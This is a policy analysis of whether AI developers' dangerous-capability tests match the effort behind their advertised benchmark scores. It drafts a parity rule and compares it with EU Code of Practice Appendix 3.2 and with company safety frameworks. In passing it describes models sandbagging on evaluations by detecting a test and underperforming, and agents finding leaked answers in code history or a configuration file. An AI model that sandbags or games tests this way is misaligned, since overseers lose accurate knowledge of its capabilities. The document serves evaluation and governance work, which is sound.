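Matching the launch settings would sometimes spoil the danger test. A model with web access may look up the answers, so NAAIMES advises testers to switch the internet off unless the test needs it. If the headline claim relied on web search, the developer could give the model a filtered search tool for the danger test, or explain what the model lost by not having one.

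A developer may also believe that a setting makes no difference, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5's ordinary results as strong proxies for the "pro" setting. Under a parity rule, the developer would have to support that belief by running a sample of tasks with and without the setting. With only 30 tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so the developer could easily miss a 20-point gap.

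A tight launch date should not count as an excuse, because the developer sets the date. The developer should write down its reason before it sees the final results. Otherwise it can look for reasons to keep whichever set-up gave the reassuring score.

### A draft assembled from existing proposals

METR's 2024 guidelines cover most of what a rule needs on settings. They don't mention advertising, but a developer that followed them would already have to use its launch scaffold in danger tests or justify leaving it out. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is much vaguer. It recommends careful attention to "proper elicitation" and consistent testing protocols across models.

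Some outside evaluators match their tests to the product instead. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. SecureBio tests unreleased models in a set-up as close as possible to what customers will get, including tools and reasoning settings. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. Tests matched to the product would miss a headline score that depended on a scaffold customers never get.

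The closest to an explicit call for parity comes from a reader who, in a comment under Stein-Perlman's critique, asks for "an equivalence of capability and risks benchmarks". The reader reasons that a model clever enough to beat a given benchmark is good enough to help with a chemical or biological attack. Inferring danger directly from the advertised score is bolder than a parity rule, which only governs how hard the developer looks for danger.

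None of these proposals states the full rule. Assembled from their parts, it might read:

1. When a developer promotes a model with a numerical result on a named test, it records the version, prompts, tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, token budget per attempt, number of attempts and scoring method.
2. When the developer relies on a dangerous-capability evaluation to conclude that the model is below a threshold, it matches or exceeds the settings behind the most similar headline claim and removes safety refusals.
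3. The developer tries the scaffold behind that claim on a sample of the danger tasks and uses whichever scaffold scores higher.
4. The developer runs the safety team's set-up on the advertised benchmark and explains or fixes any shortfall beyond a tolerance it set in advance.
5. The developer may depart from these terms if it records its reason and evidence before seeing the final results.
6. If the developer knows of an easy way to raise the danger score further, it uses it, even if it has met every other term.

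The draft rule combines settings parity and result parity. It leaves out effort parity because hours are hard to count and easy to pad. Effort is still the best guide when no set-up used at launch fits the dangerous-capability test, as often happens in biology.

### Whether the effort is affordable

The argument for the rule starts from the fact that a developer that publishes a score has shown it can make the effort needed to get that score. But it may have made that effort for only one benchmark, and a safety team has dozens of tests to run.

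A large company can probably afford the computing costs. AISI paid an average of $10 for a long hacking run, so running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000. At AISI's highest cost of $60 per run, the total would be $60,000. Engineering time may be scarcer. The draft reduces the time needed by letting the safety team borrow a scaffold that the company has already built.

A developer could also save money by screening models with cheap tests. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute advises starting with lightweight tests and running deeper ones where those show a signal. Stein-Perlman accepts weak elicitation if the developer leaves a large enough safety margin, but warns that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. A screening test should therefore clear a model only if its score would stay below the threshold even after adding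 the largest gains from better elicitation that testers have seen on similar tasks.

NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. An outside tester with little money has a stronger case for using one than the developer does, since the developer has already paid to run its model at full strength once.

### When the advertised score is inflated

An advertised score can also overstate what the effort achieved. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, describes how models can find answers that testers left accessible. On SWE-bench Verified, a model can find the solution in the stored history of a project's code. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, agents found the answer in a configuration file. STREAM cites research showing that companies have sometimes tested several versions of a model to overfit to particular benchmarks.

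An inflated score matters little for settings parity, since the safety team can copy the settings either way. For result parity, it sets a target that an honest set-up can't reach. Suppose 10 of the advertised 80 points came from leaked answers. The safety team should then aim for 70%, and the developer should also correct its public claim. It shouldn't be able to tell customers that the model scores 80% while telling safety reviewers that the figure is too high to use.

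The developer should have to prove that the score is inflated. METR asks evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorization before they exclude a high score, and the same standard would work here. An independent score is useful but doesn't settle whether the developer's score is inflated. CAIS, for example, tests every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same command-line scaffold. If CAIS's score is lower than the developer's, the developer may have cheated or may have used a better scaffold.

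### Whether users or attackers could match it

The next premise is that someone misusing the model could put in as much effort as the launch team. This is nearly certain if the company sells the scaffold behind the headline claim, because a subscription gives the user all that engineering. A private scaffold gives some protection, but outsiders can build their own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites researchers who used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve a model's results on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times.

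The computing budget is often affordable too. One example in STREAM is a small group of novices trying to make a biological weapon with about $15,000. If they spent a tenth of that on the model, they could afford 25 to 150 runs at the prices AISI paid for its long hacking tests.

Why should a rule refer to advertising at all, rather than to attackers? Google DeepMind defines good elicitation by what a motivated bad actor would do, including further training, better prompts and more computation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they justify their elicitation as a match for likely attackers. It gave one policy 75% on this point and noted that the policy could include more detail about the resources attackers are assumed to have.

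It is hard to know how much effort attackers would make. Google DeepMind points out that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear place to stop. It thinks that putting in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for quality, is probably too conservative, but says the right amount "remains an open question".

Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers' labor and skill with those of the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. But no team can stand in for everyone who works on AI. When outsiders publish a better scaffold or training method, terrorists can use it too, so the developer has to repeat its tests with the new method. Redwood Research adds that this works only while the model stays secure on the developer's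 servers, because the developer can't respond by tightening access once someone has stolen the weights.

By this standard, a launch team is probably more skilled than a lone attacker, but it aimed that skill at winning benchmarks. A government hacking unit might be more skilled than the launch team. Matching attackers is therefore the better goal, but matching headline claims is easier to enforce because the developer has a record of what it did. A drafter can require both and apply the higher standard for each threat. Google DeepMind's worry about wasted effort applies less to parity with headline claims, since most of that work is already done.

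### Whether a weaker test understates the risk

A test with less effort doesn't necessarily understate the risk in every setting. A scaffold that helps a model fix software may do nothing for its knowledge of viruses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. The gains from elicitation also vary by subject. According to NAAIMES, extra reasoning effort helps much more in some subjects than in others, and advanced mathematics is among those that can gain most.

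The safety team therefore has to separate general improvements from specialized ones. Better memory handling, more attempts and a higher token limit take little work to try in any subject. The team can leave out a tool that runs software tests. For biology, the equivalent might be a good literature search or a program that predicts protein structures, and for these the launch team's work is useful only as a measure of effort. If the company spent 30 days building tools for a coding benchmark, two days on tools for its main biology test looks like too little.

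*The Elicitation Game* gives another reason to try more than one method. Its results suggest that combining techniques reveals more of a model's hidden ability, and it recommends fine-tuning where possible.

The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a weaker test may understate the risk, and that the developer is best placed to check whether it does. The developer has the model, the scaffold and the launch team's records, while an outsider often has none of them.

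### How developers might respond

Developers could avoid the rule by publishing less. A company might drop its most impressive scores, replace them with slogans or leave outside testers to publish them. Customers compare models by their scores, so a company that gave up headline claims altogether would lose sales. Counting outside scores that the developer repeats would stop it from using them to get around the rule, and the drafter could also count scores that it shows privately to customers or investors. A developer might instead advertise only what its safety team's set-up can achieve. That would satisfy the rule without improving the danger tests, but customers and safety reviewers would at least hear about the same level of performance.

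Developers are more likely to respond by hiding their settings than by hiding their scores, because a good scaffold is a trade secret and some details of a biology test are dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive information if the developer shares it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then publicly confirms the relevant facts. A parity rule could treat scaffolds the same way.

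A safety team may also treat the minimum as a target and stop once it has matched the launch settings, even if it knows that another week's work would raise the score. Precise wording helps a little. To discourage superficial compliance, STREAM replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how developers built a test, with specific ones about who wrote the test questions and who checked the answers. A rule could likewise require the team to report which scaffolds it tried, what each one scored and why the team stopped.

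METR would also have testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to find one. If that team succeeds, the original danger test was too weak, even if it matched every setting behind the headline claim.

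## What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice gives them one way to meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues; "the Code" for short) covers dangerous-capability tests. Its ten commitments cover testing for severe risks, protecting models and reporting to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

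Signing the code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the AI Act but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The Code applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Every signatory must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

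### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation in fewer than 200 words. Its general requirement is to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The glossary defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model can do, so that testers can accurately measure the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained". A test at default settings therefore doesn't comply if a better set-up would probably reveal more abilities.

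The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available at the time. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors run the same one. For instance, the Future of Life Institute found that none of seven developers reported task-specific fine-tuning, but an eighth couldn't cite that finding to justify leaving it out. However, the Code doesn't require fine-tuning. It lists fine-tuning as an example, along with changes to test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

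The chosen techniques must minimize the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test, such as sandbagging (performing worse than it could). The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms. Copying the launch team's settings would do little about sandbagging, because a launch team has no reason to search for a dangerous ability that the model hides.

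Appendix 3.2 then sets two minimum standards. First, the developer must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario. The developer writes those scenarios, so it has some control over how hard it has to try. A few good prompts and a web search might be enough for a biology scenario involving a lone novice, while testers may need fine-tuning and custom tools for one involving a well-funded group.

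The Code gives no budget for these attackers, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe an outside group of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a developer based a hacking scenario on the same group, a tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 long hacking runs at the $10 average that AISI reported. A test that stopped after a few short attempts would use far less than such a group could spend.

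The other minimum standard is to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Expected use includes products the developer has planned or is considering. It also includes existing products that use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A popular coding agent built on a competitor's model could therefore set the standard for a new model's hacking tests.

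The glossary also defines "use" to include use by the developer, so an agent system that only the developer's own researchers work with could count as expected use. "Model" generally covers all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. A specially trained coding version that raises the risk of cyberattacks would count, even if the developer sells it separately.

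### The time and resources testers must get

Appendix 3.4 requires the developer to give the safety team the access, money and time this work needs. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its private reasoning, its raw outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's example of that version is a helpful-only model, "if it exists", so this clause doesn't oblige a developer to make one. Without one, the team still has to deal with refusals some other way.

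The Code requires computing budgets that allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but it doesn't set a token budget. One way to show that the runs were long enough would be to check, as McFadyen and colleagues did, whether the score was still rising at the token cap.

The developer must also provide enough engineering support for the team to inspect its results and fix software bugs or refusals that could make the model look less capable. METR's advice on spurious failures is similar, but developers that sign the Code commit to providing this support. The Code lists rerunning tests with stronger and weaker prompts as one way to show that a result is accurate.

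The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most risks and test methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analyzing the results. The wording suggests that the 20 days apply to each method rather than to the whole set of tests. If so, a safety team that spent only two days on each test would need a good reason. Two days might be justified for rerunning an existing automated test, since the Code takes the novelty of the method into account, but probably not for adapting a new agent test to an unfamiliar model.

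Outside evaluators must get adequate resources on the same terms. Adequacy always depends on what the risk and the test method require. A company could therefore give its launch team ten times as many engineers as its safety team and still comply, as long as the safety team had enough.

### Whether these duties amount to parity

Appendix 3.2 doesn't mention public claims, and the rest of the Code doesn't require a comparison of danger tests with launch tests. Appendix 3.2 may still imply parity, depending on how it is read. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different commitment by considering its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. Reading Appendix 3.2 the same way supports parity for some headline claims but not for others.

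A developer might advertise a score of 80% on a software benchmark while its safety team's set-up gets only 62% from the same model. The glossary's definition of elicitation covers abilities that can likely be attained, and the launch team has already attained 80%. The Code also requires the developer to report the risk from the model when "fully elicited (pursuant to Appendix 3.2)". The developer would struggle to claim that the safety team's set-up fully elicits the model while advertising a score 18 points higher. It could argue that the gap comes from something irrelevant to hacking, but it would need evidence.

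The headline claim may also show how the developer expects people to use the model. If the developer sells the coding scaffold used to get the 80% score, that scaffold is part of a planned product, and the hacking tests need an equivalent scaffold, though not necessarily an identical one. If a simpler scaffold does better on the hacking tests, the duty to minimize under-elicitation requires the developer to use it, as does the draft parity rule.

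A reading of the Code that let a developer ignore its own best set-up would also work against the Code's purpose. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, say that each measure should be read in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. They add that a risk assessment should include the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them.

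### Research-only set-ups and other weak evidence

The case for parity is weaker when the headline claim comes from a set-up that nobody outside the company will use. Suppose a developer announces a mathematics result from 500 copies of its model working together for a week, with a private program checking each step. The developer has no plans to sell this system or use it for anything else. The expected-use standard doesn't apply, because the result was a one-off demonstration. The misuse standard applies only if the relevant attackers could build something similar.

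The general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques depends on what counts as "relevant" research. The connection to hacking is fairly strong because a program can test an exploit much as another program can check a proof, so running many copies with automatic checking might work well for both. For a biology test, the developer could reasonably reply that no program can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Neither the appendix nor the glossary settles the point, but the best reading is probably that the developer should try the research set-up on some hacking tasks and can leave it out of most biology tests.

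A developer could also argue that a week of computing for every danger test would be excessive, since the Code requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk. That is a good reason to run the expensive set-up on only a small sample of tasks, but not to skip it altogether when the ordinary score is just below a threshold.

Some headline claims are weak evidence of what a model can do, even when the set-up behind them is for sale. If a score was inflated, for example by leaked answers, it doesn't show that the advertised ability is attainable. A prompt written for one benchmark may be useless on other tasks, and a score from last year's model may have come from a technique that no longer helps.

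The table compares the draft parity rule with the Code.

| Draft parity rule | Nearest duty in the Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record the settings behind each headline claim | Report how testers elicited the model in danger tests | Settings used in launch tests |
| Match the most similar headline claim and remove refusals | Use state-of-the-art elicitation, match expected use and give testers the least restricted version | A clear duty to match research-only set-ups |
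| Try the launch scaffold on some danger tasks | Use scaffolding equivalent to that in planned or considered products | Scaffolds with no expected use |
| Run the safety team's set-up on the advertised benchmark | None | The whole check |
| Record reasons for departures before seeing the final results | Keep track of key decisions and justify the choice of methods | The requirement to do so in advance |
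| Use any known easy way to raise the danger score | Minimize the risk of under-elicitation | Little or nothing |

The Code's biggest gap is that it doesn't require a check on the advertised benchmark, so a developer can describe its elicitation as state of the art without giving readers a familiar score to compare it with. In other respects the Code goes further than parity, because it covers sandbagging, attackers' methods and products built on similar models. Those duties apply even to a developer that publishes no headline claims.

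### When lighter tests are enough

Appendix 3.2 applies to the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete, at a minimum, before putting a model on the EU market. The developer must also run "lighter-touch" tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a date, an amount of training or a wider group of users. Under Measure 1.2, these tests don't have to follow Appendix 3, so they can use much weaker elicitation.

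Lighter testing makes sense during training, when a company may have dozens of intermediate versions and can't spend four weeks testing each. But the results help decide whether the developer looks more closely, so a test that is too weak can delay the stronger test that would have exposed the problem. A model that the company uses internally for months before release may get only lighter tests during that time.

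After release, the developer must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include more training, new tools, more computation while answering, and evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A headline claim could provide that evidence. For example, OpenAI's tripled scores on the ARC puzzles showed that an earlier set-up had badly understated the model's ability. A similar discovery about a set-up used in hacking tests would be a strong reason to rerun them, but a better puzzle score alone might not cast enough doubt on a biology result.

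One of the recitals allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. To meet that standard, the developer needs a result that better elicitation is very unlikely to overturn, such as a model failing every hacking exercise even when the testers give it the first half of each solution. A low score from a weak test is not enough, for example if the model failed only because it ran out of tokens.

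The Code also requires a safety margin when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties the margin should cover. In the earlier example, a 10-million-token test gave 17.5% and new safeguards were due at 25%, so the margin would have to be at least 7.5 points. To choose a sensible margin, the developer would need to run at least a few tests with larger token budgets and estimate how much they raise the score.

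### Models treated as "similarly safe"

A developer can also reduce its duties by showing, separately for each risk, that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Appendix 2.2 calls the new model "similarly safe or safer" and the earlier one the safe reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published.

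There are three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, for example in capabilities, tools or safeguards, that the developer could reasonably expect to materially raise the risk.

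Suppose a company launches Model B as a big improvement on Model A, because B scores 80% on a software benchmark and A scored 65%. The company had put Model A through the full assessment and judged its biological risk acceptable. On a 200-question virology quiz, A scored 71% and B scores 70%. The company announces that B poses a similar biological risk to A.

The quiz is too small to support that conclusion. The standard error of the difference between the scores is

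√[(0.71 × 0.29 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. Going two standard errors either way, B could be anywhere from about 10 points worse than A to about 8 points better. Getting the standard error down to 1 point would take about 4,200 questions, although comparing the two models' answers question by question would reduce that number. The Code requires the developer to allow for such measurement errors with a sufficiently wide safety margin.

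If B scored 80% at the highest reasoning effort with a scaffold that lets it work for hours, even a larger quiz at default effort with no tools couldn't detect an improvement that appears only in long tasks. AISI's hacking tests suggest that two models can also get equal scores under a tight token cap and very different scores without it. The company should run both models at B's launch settings and include at least one biology task that takes many steps, such as operating protein-design software.

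The company's advertising is also evidence of a known difference in capabilities. For cyberattacks, a 15-point gain in software skill probably rules out the exemption by itself. For biology, it depends on whether the gain comes from better programming knowledge, which may not matter much, or from better planning and tool use, which may matter a lot. A developer that wants the exemption should have to explain why the improvement it advertises doesn't help someone working on a weapon.

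If the exemption holds, Model B needs no independent outside evaluation for biological risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. But the Code doesn't expressly waive Appendix 3.2 for the developer's own tests. Even the lightweight benchmarks must follow Measure 3.2, which refers to the testing standards in Appendix 3. To justify testing B less thoroughly than A, the developer could still cite Appendix 2.2, which mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, and Measure 1.2, which allows reuse of earlier results that are still appropriate.

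The exemption could also let small increases accumulate. If each new model is 2 points better than the one before, the fifth is 10 points better than the original, even though every step looked minor. The Code limits this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment. It is less clear whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment under its own exemption has "completed" it. The safest approach is to compare every new model with the most recent one that went through all the tests.

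### How the experts drafted it and who objected

The experts wrote the Code over nine months and several drafts. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for the most advanced models, compared with ten in the final safety chapter. It also left out the key performance indicators (KPIs, or measurable targets) and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The drafters warned readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. A KPI would have suited a parity test, such as a maximum gap between the advertised score and the safety team's score. The final text relies on the phrase "state of the art", which can keep up with new techniques but is harder to check.

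The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final text of the Code overly prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But members of the European Parliament thought the Code narrowed the Act. They also complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant late changes.

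The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) criticized the third draft for weakening transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. These complaints were about the Code as a whole rather than its elicitation standard, but they suggest how each side might react to an explicit parity clause. The industry association would probably see it as another detailed demand, and CAIDP might object if the public couldn't see the results.

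### Guidance in 2026

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked the AI Office to keep explaining how to comply as the technology changed. An explanation of Appendix 3.2 would be especially useful, because its meaning changes whenever someone finds a better technique.

So far, the AI Office has concentrated on other parts of the Code. Its October 2026 report on responsibilities within companies covers Commitment 8, which requires the company's leadership to oversee the staff and computing resources for managing risk. At a July meeting with signatories, the AI Office discussed monitoring models after release and what a company may do when a competitor releases an unsafe model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The European Commission's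 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. In August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

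The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop planned for January 2027 comes closer to the parity question. It invites proposals on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Such an evaluator could look up the settings behind a headline claim and compare them with those the safety team used. The organizers plan to discuss what access would be appropriate, and their examples include access to models that the company uses only internally.

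The July 2025 text remains in force. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review should come by mid-2027. It could clarify how headline claims relate to Appendix 3.2 before then, since it can issue guidance without changing the Code.

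## What developers promise in their own policies

Many developers also make promises about testing in their own safety frameworks, whether or not they have signed the Code. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, seven included a promise, or at least a stated aim, to bring out a model's full capabilities in dangerous-capability evaluations. The seven were from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The other five, from Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI, had no such wording.

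xAI's own policy has no elicitation clause, but xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so Appendix 3.2 applies to its tests. Meta's policy has an elicitation clause, but Meta has not signed the Code, so that policy is the clearest public statement of how hard it intends to test.

None of the seven clauses mentions headline claims. To see how close each comes to requiring parity, suppose a launch post reports that a model solved 90% of a set of software tasks. The launch team allowed ten attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The safety team's hacking test allows one attempt and 10 million tokens. Would the company have broken its policy?

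### What the companies commit to

Developers differ in what their tests are supposed to match and how firmly they commit to it. The table gives the wording that METR quoted in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI has announced a rewrite.

| Company | What the tests should reflect | Key verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | What realistic attackers could do | "will perform" for basic fine-tuning; "will also consider" for attackers' other resources |
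| Microsoft | The resources of the attackers in its threat scenarios | "include"; "should be extrapolated" |
| Meta | Tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use | "seeks to"; "may" for attackers' costs |
| OpenAI | The full capability an attacker could extract | "are intended to" |
| Amazon | The outer bounds of the model's dangerous capabilities | "includes" |
| G42 | The model's best performance | "will incorporate" |
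| Google DeepMind | Systems that people will probably build with the model | "seek to" |

A company that writes "will" has made a promise. G42 would plainly break that promise if it ran its dangerous-capability tests without any elicitation. "Seek to" and "intended to" state an aim, which a company can miss without breaking a promise. "Include" describes what the company does now and leaves open whether it will continue.

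The G42, OpenAI and Anthropic policies all use firmer verbs for easier work. G42's verb is firm, but its clause sets no minimum amount of work, so G42 could probably keep its promise by improving a few prompts. OpenAI names the highest settings and the best scaffolds, but says only that its tests are intended to use them. In one clause, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised basic fine-tuning "at minimum", but promised only to consider how much a realistic attacker might gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompts.

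*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar hedging outside the elicitation clauses. Most of the companies it assessed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions, including pausing development.

### Matching a realistic attacker

Under version 2.2, which Anthropic used from May 2025 to February 2026, the company had to show that its own researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model when given enough resources for their findings to extrapolate to realistic attackers. The researchers also had to test a version of the model without safety training, because Anthropic assumed that someone might steal the weights or get around the refusals.

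The safety team in the example would have trouble meeting that standard. AISI paid an average of $10 for a long hacking run. At that price, ten attempts at one target would cost an attacker about $100, which nearly any realistic attacker could afford. A single attempt with a fifth of the tokens therefore shows much less than an attacker could achieve.

The team could still comply by extrapolating. Microsoft's policy also allows this, since it states that the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out" to those available to the attackers in each threat scenario. Suppose the model solves 12% of the hacking tasks within 2 million tokens and 19% within 10 million. If every fivefold increase adds the same 7 points, it would solve about 26% within 50 million, and the team could report that figure without doing the longer runs.

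Extrapolation works only if the score rises smoothly. On AISI's 32-step network attack, a team that stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks, and so would have forecast none at larger budgets. One attempt per task is also too few to predict pass@10. A company that relies on extrapolation should run at least a few tests at the full budget to check its forecast.

Microsoft's clause, as METR quotes it, lists the most techniques, including set-ups with several agents, optimized prompts and whichever tools and plugins will maximize the model's performance. However, it allows fine-tuning as an alternative to good prompts and scaffolds, so a team could choose prompting alone, which sometimes failed to reveal hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*.

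Meta also bases its standard on attackers, but hedges more. When it prepares a model for testing, it tries to account for the tools and scaffolds "in the current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use. This may not cover a launch scaffold that Meta keeps private, unless outsiders have built something similar. It should cover repeated attempts and long runs, since they need no special software.

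Meta may also take account of an attacker's costs and access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. A cost of $100 wouldn't justify leaving the extra attempts out of a hacking test, but the cost of materials might justify allowing fewer attempts in a biology test. Unlike the other six clauses, Meta's also covers abilities, such as automated AI research, that could make later improvements to the model easier. A tester who followed it would ask what the model can do today and what an attacker could do with it after improving it.

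As under the Code, an attacker standard can therefore require less effort than parity would, or much more, depending on which attackers the company includes in its threat scenarios.

### Highest settings and likely products

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from what an attacker could do, but then specifies what testers should use, including the highest-capability tier of system settings, the best scaffolds currently available and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it may also need to fine-tune the model for the tests.

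These settings bring safety testing much closer to parity. The highest tier would include a "pro" setting such as GPT-5's, which OpenAI left out of its safety tests. A scaffold the launch team has just used is presumably available to the safety team as well. The clause's general aim also covers the number of attempts, since an attacker could make ten, although this isn't a system setting in the ordinary sense. In the example, the safety team should therefore raise its token budget and allow more attempts, or explain why neither would help an attacker.

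The clause applies to the "deployment candidate model", the version that OpenAI is considering releasing. If a headline claim came from a special version that OpenAI has no plans to release, this wording wouldn't require the safety team to test that version. Another part of the framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in capability.

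Under-elicitation matters especially in OpenAI's automated tests because a weak test can end the investigation before anyone runs a stronger one. Before testing, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment, but it doesn't have to.

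OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world, and promises to account for that uncertainty. It doesn't specify how much to add to a score. If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it might use elicitation that overcomes the problem or make a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. An upper estimate could also help when matching the launch settings is impractical.

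Amazon's promise is shorter but stronger. Its process includes "maximal capability evaluations" to determine the outer bounds of its models' dangerous capabilities. Read literally, this comes closest to requiring parity. If a model solves more hacking tasks with ten attempts than with one, a test that allows one attempt hasn't found the outer bounds. But the clause doesn't specify tools, attempts or token budgets, and no finite set of tests can find the true limit.

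G42's clause would require much less in the example. It lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to optimize performance, overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. The safety team could use all three and still allow only one attempt, though the aim of avoiding underestimates is a reason to allow more. G42 adds that it may test a model built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. An English-only test could understate what such a model can do, a risk that the other six clauses don't address.

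Google DeepMind's clause focuses more on products than on attackers. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company seeks to give the model appropriate scaffolding and other "augmentations" so that its tests are more likely to reflect the systems people will probably build with it. This resembles the Code's expected-use standard. A customer whose software can check answers automatically will probably let the model try ten times, so the safety team should also allow ten attempts at hacking tasks.

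Google DeepMind's wording gives it a lot of discretion. It says only that it "seeks" to add "appropriate" scaffolding, to make it "more likely" that its tests reflect systems people "will likely" build. The company's 2025 paper on AI safety had set a more demanding standard, based on what a motivated bad actor would do.

### When a new score leads to new tests

A company may publish its best score months after release, once its engineers have found a better scaffold. The policies usually require new tests when the model changes, but a new scaffold can raise a score without any change to the model, as happened with OpenAI's ARC results.

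Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, requires another risk assessment for a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company uses general benchmarks, among other tests, to decide this, so a large gain in a launch post would be good evidence that a new version needs another assessment. The same gain from an old version with a new scaffold might not trigger one, because the model version hasn't changed. Amazon promises to retest deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities, which leaves a similar gap.

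OpenAI's framework goes somewhat further by covering significant changes in how the company offers a model, such as major new features, if they mean the earlier capability report no longer reasonably applies. A new agent product built on an old model could meet that test. OpenAI also promises to follow improvements in elicitation techniques generally and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

A fixed schedule deals with this problem more simply. Microsoft's policy requires a preliminary assessment at least every six months to measure progress in fine-tuning and tools. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation, even if nobody had measured how much they helped. Anthropic used a fixed period because it could not measure the effect precisely. Under either rule, a company that announced a much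 better score in March would have to assess its model again by September at the latest.

Two smaller companies tie their safety work directly to capability benchmarks. Magic, which develops coding models, promised to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and to do so before substantial further development or public release. Of the policies METR compared, Magic's links a capability score to danger testing most directly. But it has no elicitation clause, so a weak run on LiveCodeBench could delay the safety work. A parity rule would use the best score Magic had obtained, including any in its advertising.

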